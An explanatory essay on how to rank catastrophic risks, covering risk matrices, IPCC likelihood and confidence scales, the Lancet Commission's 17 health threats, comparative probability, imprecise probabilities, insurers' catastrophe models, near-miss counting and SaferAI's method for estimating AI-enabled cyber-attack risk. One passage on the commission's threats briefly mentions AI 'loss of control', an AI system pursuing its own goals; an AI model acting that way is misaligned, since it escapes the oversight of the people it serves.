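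Catastrophes tend to follow this pattern. Small asteroids, for instance, hit the Earth far more often than large ones. The earlier example is extreme, though. A matrix works better if each band of probability and severity covers values ten times as high as the one before and cells on the same diagonal share a colour, because those cells then have similar expected harms. Expected harm could still vary a hundredfold within a single cell.

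Another of Cox's results matters more for extinction. If a matrix obeys the modest rule that every red risk must be larger than every green one, it can't have a red cell in its lowest band of likelihood. That band extends down to zero, so it includes events so unlikely that their expected harm is smaller than that of some green risk. Human extinction therefore can't be red if its likelihood falls in that band. An organisation that wants to mark it red has to break the rule or divide the band so that extinction is separated from events with almost no chance of happening.

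Defenders of risk matrices say that the main benefit is the discussion. Filling in a grid makes people consider likelihood and harm separately, shows where they disagree, and leaves a record that someone can question later. Cox acknowledged that people value matrices for reasons like these, but noted that there was little rigorous research on whether matrices improved decisions. The defence is a reasonable argument for putting hazards on a grid and debating where they belong, but a group can do that without colouring the cells or using them to set a budget.

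### How likely, and how well supported

The scores in the table also don't distinguish evidence for a low score from a lack of evidence. C's 1 for capability could mean that skilled testers tried hard to carry out the step and failed, or that nobody has tested it. The 1 is a finding about C only if they tried and failed. If nobody has tested it, the true score could be anything from 1 to 4, so C's sum could be anywhere from 10 to 13 and its product anywhere from 20 to 80. C could then rank well above B when the scores are multiplied.

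The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, uses two separate scales for these questions. Its 2010 guidance for authors, by Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, defines likelihood in percentages. "Likely" means 66% to 100%, "very unlikely" 0% to 10%, and "exceptionally unlikely" 0% to 1%. Confidence has five levels, from very low to very high, based on the type, amount, quality and consistency of the evidence and the degree of agreement. Under the guidance, authors should not interpret a confidence level as a probability.

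The IPCC's 2021 report on the physical science of climate change gives a likely sea-level rise of roughly 0.6 to 1 metre by 2100 under very high emissions. It does not rule out a rise approaching 2 metres, because scientists do not understand well enough how ice sheets collapse. The report gives that figure low confidence, which means that the evidence is too thin to say how probable the larger rise is. A town that took "low confidence" to mean "unlikely" and built its sea wall for 1 metre would have misread the report.

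Low confidence doesn't mean high probability either. It means that new evidence could easily change the judgement, in either direction.

A ranking should therefore have a separate column for strength of evidence. Extinction from a natural hazard that humans have survived for hundreds of thousands of years would be labeled "unlikely, strong evidence", while extinction from a technology that nobody has built would be labeled "unlikely, weak evidence". Both might be in the same tier today, but only the technology needs an early review.

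### The Lancet Commission's 17 threats

In October 2026, a commission set up by the medical journal *The Lancet* published an assessment that combines several of these procedures. Natalia Kanem, a former head of the United Nations Population Fund, and Christopher Murray, director of the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME) at the University of Washington, led its 35 members. The commission began with hundreds of possible threats to health between 2025 and 2100 and kept 17. According to HealthStat.gr's *Αυτές είναι οι μεγαλύτερες απειλές για τη Δημόσια Υγεία*, it kept a threat only if the threat could cause the loss of at least 1 billion years of healthy life, there were enough data to model it, and policy could make a substantial difference.

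The unit is the disability-adjusted life-year (DALY), which is one year of healthy life lost to illness, disability or early death. Dockrill (2026), in *Experts Identified The Gravest Health Threats Facing Humanity*, reports that 1 billion DALYs is equivalent to about two COVID-19 pandemics. MixNews' *Ожирение, ядерная война и ИИ* (2026) gives these figures for some of the threats:

| Threat | Avoidable loss by 2100 (billion DALYs) |
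|---|---|
| Obesity | 23.1 |
| Low educational attainment | 16.1 |
| Income inequality | 13.8 |
| Malicious use of AI | 10.4 |
| Nuclear conflict and the famine after it | 9.35 |
| Poor mental health | 9.35 |
| Climate change | 1.89 |

"Avoidable" here means the difference between a plausible best future and a plausible worst one, which the commission estimated for each threat, as World Health Summit's *Launch of the Findings from the Lancet Commission* explains. The figures therefore measure how much harm people could prevent. If one disease will cause 20 billion DALYs whatever anyone does, and another will cause 5 billion that a vaccine could prevent, the figures include only the 5 billion. That is a sensible basis for deciding what to work on, but the table doesn't rank threats by how dangerous they are.

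The commission arranged the threats in a pyramid rather than simply sorting them by this number. Malicious AI and nuclear conflict are at the top because they have the potential to cause human extinction by 2100. The other 15 are below them as "major catastrophic threats", and a wider set of health risks forms the base. Obesity is therefore in a lower tier than AI, although its figure is more than twice as large. This choice is defensible, since extinction can't be reversed and a total of lost years up to 2100 leaves out everyone who would have lived later. But it also means that the top tier is based on the potential for extinction, while the table measures lost years.

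The figures also vary widely in how well they are supported. Nuclear conflict and poor mental health share the same figure, 9.35 billion, yet mental illness affects people every year and a worldwide nuclear famine has never happened. CNN's *Researchers warn of 17 global threats to health and humanity by 2100* similarly contrasts the figure for AI, which is theoretical because no malicious AI event has yet affected the whole world, with the figure for obesity, which draws on more empirical data. An extra column for strength of evidence would have shown these differences in the table.

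The commission offered past accidents and close calls as evidence that the risk of nuclear war "is not hypothetical". Common Dreams' *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity* quotes the commission's count of 22 accidents with nuclear weapons and 21 close calls between 1948 and 2010. That is about one close call every three years, so the first step of the pathway is fairly common, but the count doesn't show how often a close call leads to war. The chance of war in 75 years would be about 22% if 1 in 100 close calls led to war, and about 0.25% if 1 in 10,000 did.

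### What the commission left out

Dockrill reports why the commission left out other threats that might cause extinction. Asteroids and supervolcanoes were very unlikely to strike this century. Nobody has made mirror life (hypothetical microbes whose molecules would be mirror images of those in ordinary life), and it is too early to quantify the danger.

The earlier figures for natural hazards let us check the first reason. If supereruptions happen at most once every 15,000 years, the chance of one in 75 years is up to 0.5%. RAND estimated that one would kill hundreds of millions to billions of people. Assuming a 0.5% chance and 40 years of healthy life lost per death, the expected loss would be 0.1 billion DALYs for 500 million deaths and 1 billion for 5 billion deaths. Supervolcanoes would therefore miss the commission's threshold for most of that range and just reach it at the top.

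They are a weaker candidate for the extinction tier. On the tightest limit from past survival, 1 in 870,000 a year, all natural causes together have at most a 0.009% chance of ending humanity in 75 years. On the most cautious limit, 1 in 14,000 a year, the maximum is about 0.5%. A tier for anything with a "non-zero" risk of extinction, Kanem's phrase at the launch, would still have to include them. The commission must also have applied some minimum probability, and readers need to know that minimum to judge whether AI and nuclear war exceed it.

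Mirror life is a different case, because it was excluded for lack of data, which does not mean its probability is low. Requiring enough data to model a threat is reasonable for a table of numbers. But malicious AI has no record of global catastrophes either, and the commission included it by relying on forecasts. A separate list of threats that nobody can yet quantify would have kept readers from assuming that an omitted threat is a small one.

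### Threats that overlap

The commission calculated each burden individually, so the figures can't be added. MixNews presents 246 billion DALYs as the total for the 17 threats, but Dockrill describes it as the expected burden of all disease and injury. The figures in the table support Dockrill. The six largest add up to about 82 billion, and even if each of the other 11 threats matched the sixth largest, at 9.35 billion, the total would be only about 185 billion.

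Some of the overlap comes from how the commission defined the threats. In the passages that Common Dreams quotes, the commission lists AI deploying nuclear weapons among the ways a nuclear conflict could come about, and it also lists autonomous nuclear weapons among the malicious uses of AI. Its account of malicious AI also covers loss of control, in which an AI system pursues its own goals without anyone intending harm. Ranking pathways would require separating these and assigning each one to a single entry.

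Threats can also make each other worse. Romanello and Clark, in a commentary quoted by the newsletter International Health Policies, argue that modelled estimates can't fully capture this. They say that climate change aggravates many of the other 16 threats, and that policies designed for both health and climate could help with at least 12 of the 17. Climate change is near the bottom of the commission's figures, partly because the threats are treated one at a time. Its figure of 1.89 billion DALYs is the benefit of holding warming to about 1.8°C instead of 4.4°C. It might rank a good deal higher if some of the harm from malnutrition, conflict and pandemics counted towards it.

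According to CNN, an editorial in *The Lancet* said the goal was to encourage action, not to rank the threats. *Top 10 Public Health Challenges in 2025*, a review of the year's main health problems, likewise says its "Top 10" reflects prominence and is not a strict order. Such statements are accurate but easy to miss. Once a report gives obesity 23.1 billion and AI 10.4 billion, journalists will put obesity first. If the authors think the evidence doesn't support that order, rounded figures or ranges would show it more clearly than a disclaimer.

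### Testing the order

Before publishing an order, an analyst can start to test how fragile it is by having several people score the pathways separately, without discussing them first. If four scorers give C a 1 for capability and a fifth gives it a 5, the average of 1.8 hides the most useful fact, that one person disagrees completely. That person may have misread the definition, or may know about an experiment that the others missed. After comparing reasons, everyone can score again, and the published ranking can show any remaining disagreement. Close agreement is reassuring only if the scorers have different sources, since five people who have read the same article will tend to make the same mistake.

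The analyst should also vary the weights. The sum in the invented table weights every criterion equally. If capability counts for more than 1.5 times as much as each of the others, B overtakes C. Few people could confidently say whether the right weight is 1.4 or 1.6, so B and C belong in the same tier. A stays above B, C and D under any positive weights because it is at least as good on every criterion. In general, only the positions already settled by dominance stay the same under all positive weights.

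The same test works on assumptions about probability. The commission had no past AI catastrophes to count, so it drew on a 2022 forecasting tournament. Anderson (2026), in *Is The World Ending?*, reports that superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.4%, while AI specialists put it at 3%. If extinction took 40 years of healthy life from each of 8 billion people, the expected loss would be 1.3 billion DALYs on the superforecasters' figure and 9.6 billion on the specialists'. The commission reached its 10.4 billion differently, and this calculation leaves out AI disasters that stop short of extinction. But it shows that the choice of forecasters can change the ranking. In the table above, AI would come below climate change with 1.3 billion and just above nuclear conflict with 9.6 billion.

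Finally, the analyst should write down the reason for each score and each exclusion. When IHME (2022) announced the commission, it named pandemics, climate change, conflict, changes in population, high body mass index and antimicrobial resistance as threats to study, along with others that might emerge. Four years later, malicious AI was in the top tier. Readers can tell whether such a change reflects new evidence or new authors only if both versions give their reasons. Analysts can also use the reasons to decide when to reassess a risk. They should reassess asteroids if astronomers find a large one on a collision course, and mirror life as soon as a laboratory comes close to making it.

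## What an order does and does not say about probability

Suppose an analyst lists five pathways in order of likelihood but gives no probabilities. Readers can derive some numbers from the order alone, but only as shares of a total probability that the order doesn't determine.

### Shares of an unknown total

If the pathways are mutually exclusive, their probabilities add up to T, the chance that one of them happens. When they are ranked from most to least likely, the third has a probability of at most T/3, because the two above it are at least as likely and the three together cannot exceed T. In general, the k-th pathway has a probability of at most T/k. The first of n pathways has a probability of at least T/n, because if it had less, so would all the others, and their sum would fall short of T.

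For five pathways, the limits are:

| Place in the order | Smallest share of T | Largest share of T |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 20% | 100% |
| 2nd | 0% | 50% |
| 3rd | 0% | 33% |
| 4th | 0% | 25% |
| 5th | 0% | 20% |

T itself could be anything up to 100%. These two invented sets of probabilities have the same order:

| Place in the order | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 20% | 0.0024% |
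| 2nd | 10% | 0.0023% |
| 3rd | 5% | 0.0022% |
| 4th | 2% | 0.0021% |
| 5th | 1% | 0.0020% |
| Total | 38% | 0.011% |

The first total is about 3,500 times the second. The top pathway is 20 times as likely as the bottom one in the first set but only 1.2 times as likely in the second. Ranking the pathways more carefully would not help, because the order is already correct in both sets.

If evidence from outside the ranking puts an upper limit on the probability of one pathway, that limit also applies to every pathway ranked below it. A lower limit applies to every pathway ranked above it. For example, the chance of a catastrophe that begins with a supereruption is at most about 0.2% over thirty years. Anyone who ranks another pathway below that one for the same period must also give it at most about 0.2%. If they think its probability is 1%, they need to change the order.

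The T/k rule fails if the pathways overlap and T is the chance that at least one of them happens. The chance that at least one of two events happens is between the larger of their probabilities and the sum of the two (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Imprecise Probabilities*, 2014). Two pathways with a 1% chance each therefore have a combined chance of 1% to 2%. If five pathways always happened together, the fifth would have probability T, which is five times the table's limit.

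### Averaging over every possible share

People who compare options on several criteria have a similar problem when they know, for example, that safety matters more to them than cost but not how much more. They use formulas to turn the order into weights. One popular formula gives *rank-order centroid weights*, which are the average of all the sets of weights that add up to one and fit the order.

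The average is easy to calculate because the possible shares lie between a few extreme cases. With five items, the first might have everything, the first two might have half each, the first three a third each, and so on down to a fifth each. The weight of each item is its average share over these five cases:

- the first gets (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5) ÷ 5, or about 0.46;
- the second gets (0 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5) ÷ 5, or about 0.26;
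- the third, fourth and fifth get about 0.16, 0.09 and 0.04.

The top pathway's 46% weight comes from an added assumption that every set of shares consistent with the order is equally plausible. Any five things ranked in any order would get the same weights, so the 46% can't be evidence of how much of the catastrophic risk the top pathway accounts for.

The weights also depend on the length of the list. The top pathway gets 75% in a list of two, 46% in a list of five and 29% in a list of ten. An author could lower that weight by adding unlikely pathways at the bottom.

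"Equally plausible" has more than one meaning. With two pathways, if we treat every share from 50% to 100% as equally plausible for the first one, its average share is 75%. If we instead treat every ratio of the second probability to the first, from 0 to 1, as equally plausible, the first pathway's average share is about 69%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a scientific example of this problem. How long ice stays in a cloud is inversely related to how fast it falls, so we can't treat all the times as equally plausible and also treat all the speeds that way.

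Centroid weights were designed for choosing among options, and *Decision Quality Using Ranked Attribute Weights* found them more accurate than two other rank-based formulas for picking the best one. *A note on using centroid weights in additive multi-criteria decision analysis* argues that which formula wins such a comparison depends entirely on how the testers define the space of possible weights. *An Empirical Comparison of Rank-Based Surrogate Weights in Additive Multiattribute Decision Analysis* instead compared formulas with the weights people had given in real decisions. One of the formulas that came closest makes each weight 0.716 times the one above it. For five items, that gives 35%, 25%, 18%, 13% and 9%, so the last item gets more than twice its centroid weight.

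None of these tests involved the probabilities of catastrophes, which can differ far more than the weights people give to safety and cost. RAND's three sizes of asteroid, which hit the Earth about once every 100 years, 100,000 years and 10 million years, provide a rough check. The centroid weights for three items are 61%, 28% and 11%. At those rates, the shares of impacts are about 99.9%, 0.1% and 0.001%, so the weight for the largest size is about 11,000 times too high.

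Centroid weights can be a reasonable placeholder when an analyst has to enter numbers and knows only the order of the risks. The analyst should label them as placeholders and still needs a value for T to convert them to probabilities.

### When the less likely catastrophe does more harm

Ranking catastrophes correctly by likelihood may not rank them correctly by expected harm, as with the three sizes of asteroid. Suppose one catastrophe has a 1 in 1,000 chance and would kill 10 million people, while another has a 1 in 10,000 chance and would kill a billion. The first is ten times as likely, but its expected toll is 10,000 deaths, compared with 100,000 for the second.

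The order reverses because the second catastrophe is 100 times as deadly but a tenth as likely. The less likely catastrophe has the greater expected harm whenever the ratio of the harms exceeds the ratio of the probabilities. An order of likelihood doesn't include either ratio. A separate order of deadliness would not be enough when one catastrophe is likelier and the other deadlier, because readers would still need the ratios to compare expected harm.

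Ranking catastrophes by probability and ranking them by expected deaths are sure to give the same order only when the likelier catastrophe is also at least as deadly. A narrow definition of the harm can prevent most reversals. If every entry is an event that kills between 10 and 20 million people, no entry is more than twice as deadly as another, so two entries can switch places only if their probabilities differ by less than a factor of two. A threshold such as "at least 10 million deaths" doesn't limit reversals in this way, because it covers everything from 10 million deaths to extinction.

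### Ranking combinations of pathways

A list that ranks pandemics above asteroid impacts, supereruptions and nuclear wars also does not show whether those three together are more likely than a pandemic. A planner could ask this to judge how often people might need food that grows without sunlight. In the first invented set of probabilities above, the top pathway is more likely than the next two combined (20% against 15%), but in the second set it is less likely (0.0024% against 0.0045%).

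The study of *comparative probability* deals with orders that include such combinations. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti proposed conditions for the relation "at least as likely as", which van Eijck and Renne (2014), in *Belief as Willingness to Bet*, set out. In words, they are:

- a certain event is more likely than an impossible one;
- every event is at least as likely as an impossible one;
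- of any two events, one is at least as likely as the other;
- if X is at least as likely as Y, and Y is at least as likely as Z, then X is at least as likely as Z;
- adding the same event to both sides of a comparison doesn't change it, as long as that event can't happen together with either of them.

If a laboratory leak is more likely than a terrorist release, then "a leak or a natural outbreak" must be more likely than "a terrorist release or a natural outbreak", assuming that only one of the three can happen.

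According to *Ordinal Subjective Foundations for Finite-domain Probability Agreement* (Snow, 2005), de Finetti returned to this subject in 1949 because his friend George Polya thought numbers should play little part in describing beliefs. De Finetti conjectured that any order meeting the conditions would match some set of probabilities. If he had been right, passing these simple checks would have been enough to guarantee that probabilities existed to fit a person's comparisons.

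Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg proved him wrong in 1959 with an example that has five outcomes. Suppose exactly one of V, W, X, Y and Z will happen, and someone ranks all 32 combinations of them, including "none" and "all". Maclagan, in *Boolean Term Orders and the Root System B_n*, gives a complete order that meets the conditions and includes these four judgements:

- V or W is more likely than Y;
- V or Y is more likely than W or X;
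- W or Y is more likely than V or Z;
- X or Z is more likely than V, W or Y.

No probabilities can satisfy all four judgements, even though each looks reasonable on its own. If we write the probabilities as v, w, x, y and z, the four left-hand sides add up to 2v + 2w + x + 2y + z, and so do the four right-hand sides. But each left-hand side is supposed to be larger than its right-hand side, so the left-hand total would have to be larger too.

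Snow uses bets to describe what goes wrong. Someone who holds this order chooses one side of each judgement and wins $1 for each choice that comes true. They would choose the left side every time and expect to win more than they would with the right. But both sets of bets pay $2 if V, W or Y happens and $1 if X or Z happens.

The missing condition rules out this kind of mistake. The logician Dana Scott gave a simple version in 1964, which Konek explains in *Comparative Probabilities*. It applies to two lists with the same number of events, where as many events on the first list as on the second will come true whatever happens. The condition forbids judging every event on the first list to be at least as likely as its partner on the second, and at least one to be strictly more likely. An order over all combinations that meets this condition and de Finetti's basic ones always matches some set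 of probabilities.

The conflict can be quite small. Maclagan shows that reversing the first judgement, along with the comparisons that follow directly from it, produces an order that matches weights of 7, 10, 16, 20 and 22. V then has a probability of 7/75, or about 9%, and Z has 22/75, or about 29%. With four outcomes or fewer, de Finetti's conditions are enough to guarantee that some set of probabilities matches the order.

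### Why a simple list always fits

A ranking of single, mutually exclusive pathways never runs into this contradiction, because it doesn't rank combinations of pathways. We can always match it with probabilities by giving the lowest-ranked pathway one unit of probability, the one above it two units, and so on up the list. The units can be any size that keeps the total at or below 100%, and the gaps can be uneven, so infinitely many sets of probabilities match any such ranking.

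The list is therefore consistent only because it leaves so much out. Konek gives the example of a game show with a car behind one of three doors. A contestant can, without contradiction, think door *a* is the most likely and door *c* the least likely, but have no opinion on whether *a* is more likely than *b* and *c* together.

Ranking more combinations of outcomes narrows the range of probabilities that fit the ranking, and exact ties can narrow it to a single set. Suppose exactly one of A, B and C will happen. If A is exactly as likely as "B or C", and B is exactly as likely as C, then the probabilities must be 50%, 25% and 25%. People can rarely make such exact judgements about catastrophes.

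Another way to get numbers is to add events with known probabilities to the list. In his earlier work, de Finetti derived specific probabilities by comparing events with an unlimited supply of others that he assumed were equally likely. Later authors suggested using imaginary coin tosses. The chance of seven heads in a row is about 0.8%, and the chance of ten in a row is about 0.1%, so placing a catastrophe between those two gives it a probability between about 0.1% and 0.8%. The placement is still a judgement, and may be a bad one, but the coin tosses give the list a numerical scale.

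### Does acting on a ranking require probabilities?

Some Bayesians would object that someone who ranks risks already has probabilities for them and is merely declining to state them. They hold that people's choices reveal their beliefs. Gilboa and Schmeidler's *Cognitive Foundations of Probability* traces this idea to Frank Ramsey, Bruno de Finetti and Leonard Savage, who argued that a person's preferences can, in principle, determine a unique set of probabilities. If someone pays 10 cents for a ticket worth $1 if an event happens, they are acting as though the event's probability is at least 10%. If they refuse to pay 30 cents, they are acting as though it is at most 30%.

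There is much truth in this. Someone who ranks a pathway first and then spends nothing on it has assumed something about how likely it is, how harmful it is, or whether anything would help. But these two choices are consistent with any probability from 10% to 30%. To get a single number, we have to assume that the person has a definite preference at every price in between. The disagreement is largely about whether a reasonable person must have such preferences.

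Contrary to a common reply, the choice people eventually have to make may not show what they prefer. They may be undecided, which is different from being indifferent. Suppose someone can't choose between a ticket that pays $100 if a laboratory creates mirror life by 2050 and one that pays $100 if a new pandemic starts by then. Raising one prize to $101 would settle the matter if they thought the two events exactly equally likely, but it may make no difference if they have little idea how the probabilities compare.

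People also make choices that no single probability can explain. In a problem Daniel Ellsberg devised in 1961, an urn holds 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, but would also rather bet on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow". The first preference implies that they think red is more likely than blue. Adding yellow to both bets should not change that, but the second preference implies the opposite.

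These choices make sense if people use a set of probabilities. Red has a probability of 1/3, while blue could have anything from 0 to 2/3. Someone who judges each bet by its worst case will value a bet on red at 1/3 and a bet on blue at 0. "Blue or yellow" has a probability of 2/3, whereas "red or yellow" might have only 1/3. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the pattern is common but that some experiments found it less often than expected. People may also suspect that whoever offers the bet has rigged the urn.

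The philosopher Mark Kaplan makes the stronger claim that someone with a precise probability for everything is "not giving evidence its due". Experiments on how people behave can't settle this, because it is a claim about what the evidence justifies. If a coin has landed heads in about half of 100 tosses, that evidence justifies a probability of heads close to 50%. For an untossed coin that might be biased to any extent, the evidence arguably justifies only the full range from 0 to 100%. Writing 50% for both hides the difference in strength of evidence.

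Some philosophers reject this. Miriam Schoenfield argues that evidence always supports a precise probability, and that people may fall short of it only because their reasoning is limited. Others say that a single probability can represent weak evidence well enough, because new evidence will move it further. One head would barely change our opinion of the first coin but could change our opinion of the second a lot. Even if Schoenfield is right, someone ranking catastrophes can't report a precise probability that nobody can work out.

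### What a set of probabilities can decide

A set of probabilities can still support a definite conclusion if every probability in it supports that conclusion. Suppose a catastrophe that would kill 10 million people has a probability between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000, which gives 1,000 to 10,000 expected deaths. Another would kill a billion people and has a probability between 1 in 50,000 and 1 in 10,000, which gives 20,000 to 100,000. The second has more expected deaths whichever probabilities we choose from these ranges, even though it is never the more likely of the two. If its probability could be as low as 1 in a million, its expected deaths could be as few as 1,000, and the probabilities we chose would determine which catastrophe had more.

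Using a set of probabilities can also lead someone to pass up a certain gain. Adam Elga, a philosopher who thinks probabilities should be precise, describes two bets on the same event. The first loses $10 if the event happens and wins $15 if it doesn't. The second wins $15 if it happens and loses $10 if it doesn't. Taking both guarantees a profit of $5. But suppose someone's probabilities for the event range from 10% to 80%. The first bet loses money on average at 80%, and the second does at 10%, so a cautious person could turn down each in turn. Someone with a single probability would always want at least one of the bets, because the first loses money on average only above 60% and the second only below 40%.

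Defenders of sets of probabilities can answer that a sensible person would consider both bets together. That helps when the second bet is foreseeable, but governments often have to decide about one risk before they know what the next decision will be. Bradley, who favours these sets, applied them to climate decisions and reached largely negative conclusions, because choosing under such severe uncertainty is difficult with any method.

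Ranking catastrophes by probability, without numbers, allows their total probability to be anything from almost zero to 100%. The ranking can still settle a choice between two measures that cost the same, work equally well and prevent equally harmful catastrophes, because the measure against the likelier catastrophe prevents at least as much expected harm, whatever the probabilities are.

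## Adding probabilities when a decision needs them

Ranking risks by likelihood is not enough when the available measures differ in cost or effect. Suppose a measure costs $1 billion and would halve the chance of a catastrophe that kills 10 million people. If a government is willing to pay $5 million to save a life, the measure has to save at least 200 lives on average. It would save 5 million lives multiplied by the probability of the catastrophe, so it is worth buying if that probability is above 1 in 25,000. The government needs to know whether the probability is above that threshold, but it doesn't need an exact figure.

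Analysts estimate such probabilities in several ways, some based on thousands of recorded events and others on little more than opinion, but the resulting numbers look the same.

### From small asteroids to large ones

The method with the most support from data is to count smaller events of the same physical kind and extrapolate. Nobody has recorded an asteroid impact that caused a worldwide famine. But people have observed thousands of small impacts, as Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) point out in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, and physics connects the small ones to the large ones. RAND's rough intervals are enough to show how the calculation works:

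1. Relate size to energy. An asteroid's mass grows with the cube of its diameter, so one that is ten times as wide hits with about 1,000 times the energy, if its speed and density are the same.
2. Fit a curve to the impacts that happen often enough to count. Asteroids 30 metres across arrive about every 100 years, and those 300 metres across about every 100,000 years. Over this range, an impact with 1,000 times the energy is 1,000 times rarer.
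3. Extend the curve. It implies that a 3,000-metre asteroid arrives about every 100 million years.
4. Check the result against other evidence. RAND's figure for that size is 10 million years, so the extrapolated rate is ten times too low. Large asteroids are more common than the small ones suggest, which astronomers can discover with telescopes instead of waiting for one to hit.
5. Work out which size would cause the catastrophe. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, researchers can use data from nuclear weapons tests and a few assumptions from physics to calculate what it would take to darken the sky with dust and make farming collapse worldwide.

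Suppose the last step gives 1 kilometre (an invented figure). Between 300 and 3,000 metres, RAND's intervals grow with the square of the diameter, so the average interval between impacts for a 1-kilometre asteroid is 100,000 × (1,000 ÷ 300)², or about 1.1 million years. The chance of an impact in the next thirty years is about 1 in 37,000. If farming could survive anything smaller than 3 kilometres, the chance would be about 1 in 330,000.

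The frequency of impacts can be called an actuarial estimate, because it comes from recorded events of the same kind and researchers can state its error. That error isn't small, since the same curve gives one impact by a 5-kilometre asteroid every 28 million years, whereas the comparison with the collider used one every 6 million. The estimated number of deaths is not actuarial, because nobody has a record of what large impacts do to people.

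Other hazards are harder to extrapolate. Beard, Rowe and Fox, in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, describe attempts for solar flares, influenza and biological attacks, each of which assumes that the size of the harm follows a particular mathematical curve. Some analysts chose a power law, in which multiplying the harm by a fixed amount always divides the probability by a fixed amount. Others chose an exponential curve, in which adding a fixed amount of harm does so. Both can fit the small events equally well, as in this invented case:

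| Deaths in one attack | Chance under a power law | Chance under an exponential curve |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10 | 10% | 10% |
| More than 100 | 1% | 1% |
| More than 1,000 | 0.1% | 1 in a trillion |

An analyst who has seen only small attacks can't tell which column is right. The mechanism may also change with size. We can learn little about a contagious virus that could kill ten million people from a poisoning that kills ten, whereas a 3-kilometre rock obeys the same laws of motion as a 30-metre one. Even for solar storms, which are purely physical, one researcher compared his estimate with another's and concluded that the probability was "somewhere between vanishingly unlikely and surprisingly likely".

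### How insurers model a storm

Insurers have the same difficulty with hurricanes, because the worst possible storm has probably not happened yet. They deal with it by using catastrophe models, which have four parts. The hazard part lists possible storms and how often each could occur. The exposure part records what the insurer covers and where. The vulnerability part estimates the damage each storm would do to that property, and the loss part converts the damage into money.

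Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 coastal houses worth $300,000 each, so its exposure is $3 billion. With three invented storms, the model looks like this:

| Storm | Annual chance | Share of value destroyed | Loss | Average loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 1 in 10 | 1% | $30 million | $3 million |
| Severe | 1 in 100 | 10% | $300 million | $3 million |
| Extreme | 1 in 1,000 | 40% | $1.2 billion | $1.2 million |

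The average loss is $7.2 million a year, or $720 per house. The insurer can also see that it has about a 1.1% chance each year of losing $300 million or more in a storm, and can hold enough money to survive that loss.

A real model includes far more artificial storms. Woo explains that modellers try to cover every possible event as thoroughly as they can, but that a surprising event may always prove the list incomplete.

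The extreme storm in the table may never have occurred, but its figures still depend on measurements of many real storms and on insurance claims from past hurricanes, which show how damage rises with wind speed. The result can therefore reasonably be called actuarial, in a broader sense than a count of past losses.

A model of a supereruption could use the same four parts, but an analyst would have to estimate the vulnerability by judgement. The model would produce a precise-looking expected number of deaths, though that number would not be an actuarial estimate.

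### Counting disasters that nearly happened

Woo suggests getting more out of a short record by expanding each past event into a set of possible events. The analyst asks what small changes would have made the event worse and how likely each change was, then lists the alternative losses with their probabilities.

In October 1991, a wildfire in the hills east of San Francisco Bay destroyed more than 3,800 homes and killed 25 people. Firefighters contained it only when the wind changed. Woo estimates from decades of Californian weather records that the wind had a few percent chance of lasting another half-day. The fire might then have cost far more than its actual $2.7 billion. If there was a 3% chance of a $10 billion loss (both figures are invented), the event should count as a loss of 0.97 × 2.7 + 0.03 × 10, or about $2.9 billion.

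For a catastrophe that has never happened, the estimate has to come entirely from near misses. Suppose an 80-year record contains no catastrophe but four near misses, which had chances of 10%, 5%, 3% and 2% of becoming one. Those chances add up to 0.2 expected catastrophes in 80 years, or one every 400 years. This is far more specific than the upper limit of 3.7% a year that comes from only counting the years without a catastrophe.

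Data cannot always supply the four percentages. Weather records can show how often a dry wind lasts another half-day, but no record shows how often a false nuclear alarm leads to a launch. If each of the four percentages were ten times lower, the estimate would fall to one catastrophe every 4,000 years. A near-miss estimate is actuarial when data establish the chance of the worse outcome. Otherwise it is an expert's opinion, though an opinion about a real event is still better than one about an imaginary event.

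Near misses are also easy to overlook. In January 2013, terrorists attacked the In Amenas gas plant in Algeria, intending to blow it up. A stray bullet caused a power cut that shut the plant down automatically. Insurers recorded the attack as a hostage crisis, so anyone searching their claims for gas plant explosions would miss it.

### Estimating one step at a time

Where there are no useful near misses either, an analyst can divide a pathway into steps and ask specialists about each one. The research organisation SaferAI published a method for doing this with AI in December 2025. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, define the risk from a type of attack as a product:

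risk = attackers × attacks per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

In an invented example, 100 criminal groups each attack 20 small companies a year, succeed 5% of the time and do $500,000 of damage per successful attack, which adds up to $50 million a year. If AI raises the number of groups to 120, the attacks per group to 25, the success rate to 8% and the damage per successful attack to $550,000, the total rises to $132 million. That is 2.6 times the original risk, although no single factor rose by more than 60%.

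Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied the method to cyber-attacks. They worked through six steps:

1. They chose nine scenarios by combining types of attacker, target and method. The scenarios ranged from amateurs sending fraudulent emails to espionage by the most capable states.
2. They divided each attack into steps that could fail, using a standard catalogue of hackers' tactics called MITRE ATT&CK.
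3. They estimated a baseline, the risk without any useful AI, from incident reports, case studies and the advice of specialists.
4. They chose two tests of AI models as indicators. Cybench has 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws to find, exploit or repair.
5. They asked experts how each factor would change if attackers had an AI model that could solve the tests up to a given level of difficulty.
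6. They combined the answers in a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each event has a probability that depends on the events leading to it.

For each factor, the experts gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and how confident they were that the true value lay between those two. They then discussed their answers and estimated again. A computer turned each expert's answers into a curve of plausible values, drew a value at random for every factor, and calculated the total. It repeated this many times to produce a range of totals.

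For quantities with no natural maximum, such as the number of attackers, the average of the curve is

(lower limit + 4 × most likely value + upper limit) ÷ 6

where the computer chooses the limits to fit the expert's answers. If the limits are 100 and 400 attackers and the most likely number is 120, the average is about 163. The possibility of a very large number pulls the average up.

### Nine specialists and five simulated ones

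SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. Each had to give 50 estimates per round for a single scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies. The team therefore used human experts to estimate AI's effect in that scenario only. For the other eight, it used Claude Sonnet 4.5, an AI model, which played five different cybersecurity experts.

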